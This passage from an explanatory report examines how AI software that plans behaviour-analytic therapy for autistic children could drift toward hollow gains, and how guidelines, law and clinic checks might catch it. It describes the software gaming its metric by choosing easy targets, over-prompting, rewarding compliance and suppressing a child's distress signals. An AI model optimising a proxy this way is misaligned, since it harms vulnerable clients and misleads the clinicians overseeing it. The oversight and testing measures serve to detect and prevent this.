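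The six-month rule requires evidence that the software helps, because without a demonstrated gain in half a year it is probably not worth the risk. If the software had raised mastery to ten targets a month and the child still kept 70% of them, the child would keep seven skills a month instead of 4.2. Under the same assumption of steady mastery, about four child-months of data before and after would usually be enough to detect a gain that large.

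An alarm can have a cause other than the software. For example, the share might fall because the nursery has new staff who ignore the break card. To check this, the clinic can keep a randomly chosen group of children on the analyst's plan and test them in the same way. If their share falls too, the software is probably not the cause.

Clinics also need to prepare for stopping the system. AIC-ABA requires a procedure for pausing an AI system when concerns arise, and an assessment of the risks of restarting it before those concerns are resolved. Staff need an up-to-date teaching plan they can follow without the software. *Practice Parameters* warns that vendors may automatically switch a clinic to a new version that recommends different goals, and advises clinics to sign contracts that require notice. The clinic should restart its tests after such a change, because the old results came from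 a different system.

### Testing the professional guidelines

Under both sets of guidelines, people should watch for problems like this one. AIC-ABA makes behaviour analysts responsible for everything the AI produces and tells them to treat its output as a starting point. They should measure each client's situation before introducing AI into the intervention, evaluate the system regularly (for example, every six months), and make changes when "socially meaningful outcomes are not obtained".

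The guidelines don't explain how to detect this. They tell analysts to check whether AI helps or hinders "progress toward client goals", which could mean the same goals that the software is optimising. In the worked example, an analyst doing a six-month evaluation of this kind would find ten mastered targets a month instead of six and conclude that the software was helping.

| Route of drift | Most relevant requirement in the AIC-ABA guidelines | Would it reveal the drift? |
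|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy targets | Analysts review and modify proposed goals | Only if they compare whole plans |
| Giving too much help | Analysts compare outcomes with a baseline | Only if the outcomes include unaided use elsewhere |
| Suppressing a sign of distress | AI should serve dignity, autonomy and wellbeing | No, because nobody has to measure these |
| Rewarding compliance | Analysts consider whether someone could use the tool coercively | Unlikely, because the guidelines don't mention assent |
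| Recording what the system expects | Analysts verify data quality and check for bias | Possibly, if a second observer can't see the prediction |

AIC-ABA states that specific protocols are beyond the scope of its guidelines. Jennings, Britwum and colleagues, who belong to the consortium, write that it is now working on decision aids and case examples. A rule for testing skills in new settings would be a good addition to these.

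*Practice Parameters* goes further on monitoring. It recommends that clinics specify who is responsible, how often they check and how much deviation they accept, and that they let staff report errors without fear of reprisal. It also recommends audits by people independent of the vendor, with public results where possible. But it defines "performance drift" as a change in a system's accuracy or reliability, so a check on accuracy wouldn't detect a problem if software predicted mastery more accurately every month while the skills it chose became less useful. Its example of effective decision support is a system that suggests changes when a patient's tantrums aren't decreasing, but tantrums would also decrease if the child learned to hide her distress.

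### The ethics code and the law

AIC-ABA has no authority over anyone, but the Behavior Analyst Certification Board can discipline the analysts it certifies. Its *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* (2020) requires analysts to design interventions whose results are likely to last in natural conditions, and to act when data indicate that clients aren't getting the desired outcomes. They must also consider ending a service when the client isn't benefiting or asks to stop. An analyst who kept using the software after seeing the share fall to 40% would find that decision hard to defend under the code.

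The code is weaker on assent, which analysts must obtain "when applicable". The board added a definition of assent in September 2021, according to BACB's *Ethics Codes*, a page that lists changes to the code. The definition covers vocal or nonvocal "verbal behavior" that shows willingness to take part. Research committees and service organisations that require assent set the details. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* describes an imagined analyst who can't work out when assent is "relevant", the word the code uses for research. Allen and colleagues argue that assent is always applicable. A clinic can settle this for its staff by requiring assent in every session, apart from the written exceptions.

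In August 2025, Illinois passed the first US state law specifically on AI in professional mental health care, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*. The law lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and supplementary work such as keeping records and analysing anonymised data. Mondaq's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI* adds that some of these uses require consent.

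The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* states that its purpose is to protect people who seek "therapy or psychotherapy services" from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. An ABA clinic in Illinois should get legal advice on whether the Act covers its services. Even where such a law applies, it mainly determines whether a qualified person is in charge, and that person can still approve a programme full of trivial targets.

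The vendor may not be liable when things go wrong. *Practice Parameters* notes that some states exclude AI vendors from their definition of a healthcare provider, and some have upheld licence agreements that make the provider solely responsible for interpreting the output. Ines's analyst could therefore be held responsible for software whose workings she can't inspect. The clinic should settle who is liable in the contract, and give the power to stop the software to someone whose pay doesn't depend on billed hours or mastered targets.

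### Consent and appeal

AIC-ABA requires informed consent for high-stakes AI and a clear way for clients and caregivers to question or appeal decisions that AI influenced. Staff must explain how much the AI contributed and how they will handle complaints. *Practice Parameters* adds that clinics should offer an alternative without AI where possible.

Before agreeing, Ines's parents should learn what the software counts, what it may change on its own, and that mastering more targets may not mean a better life for her. The certification board says substantial changes to an intervention may require new consent. This is hard to apply to software that adjusts the teaching every day. The limits on what the software may change help, because the clinic can ask the parents again whenever a change would go beyond them.

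An appeal to the analyst who approved the plan is unlikely to achieve much, so another analyst should hear it. Ines can't file an appeal, but repeated refusals from her should trigger the same review as a letter from her parents.

### Whether reviewers catch poor recommendations

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Neither set of guidelines gives a figure for how often behaviour analysts notice. The closest evidence from developmental services comes from the speech therapist who corrected several plans for people who stutter. The therapist knew the plans were being tested, so an analyst with 150 proposals to get through may well do worse. *Practice Parameters* asks staff to evaluate AI output critically, but it also recommends colour-coded notes for quick review and screens that demand little mental effort. By making approval quicker, these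 features could easily make careless approval more common.

A clinic can measure how often its analyst rejects poor proposals. Over three months, a colleague could mix 20 deliberately poor proposals in with the real ones, such as a goal that has failed the screen or a target the child already knows, and withdraw any that the analyst approves before they reach a child. If she rejects 18 of the 20, her true rejection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Analysts should know that the clinic runs such tests, though this may make them more careful than usual for a while.

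These planted proposals would test only whether she catches bad targets. To see whether she notices a poor overall plan, the clinic could ask her to write her own plan for one child in ten before she sees the software's version. She and a colleague could then discuss which plan would do more for the child. This takes longer than approving targets one by one, but it is the only check here that would make her ask what Ines could have learned instead.
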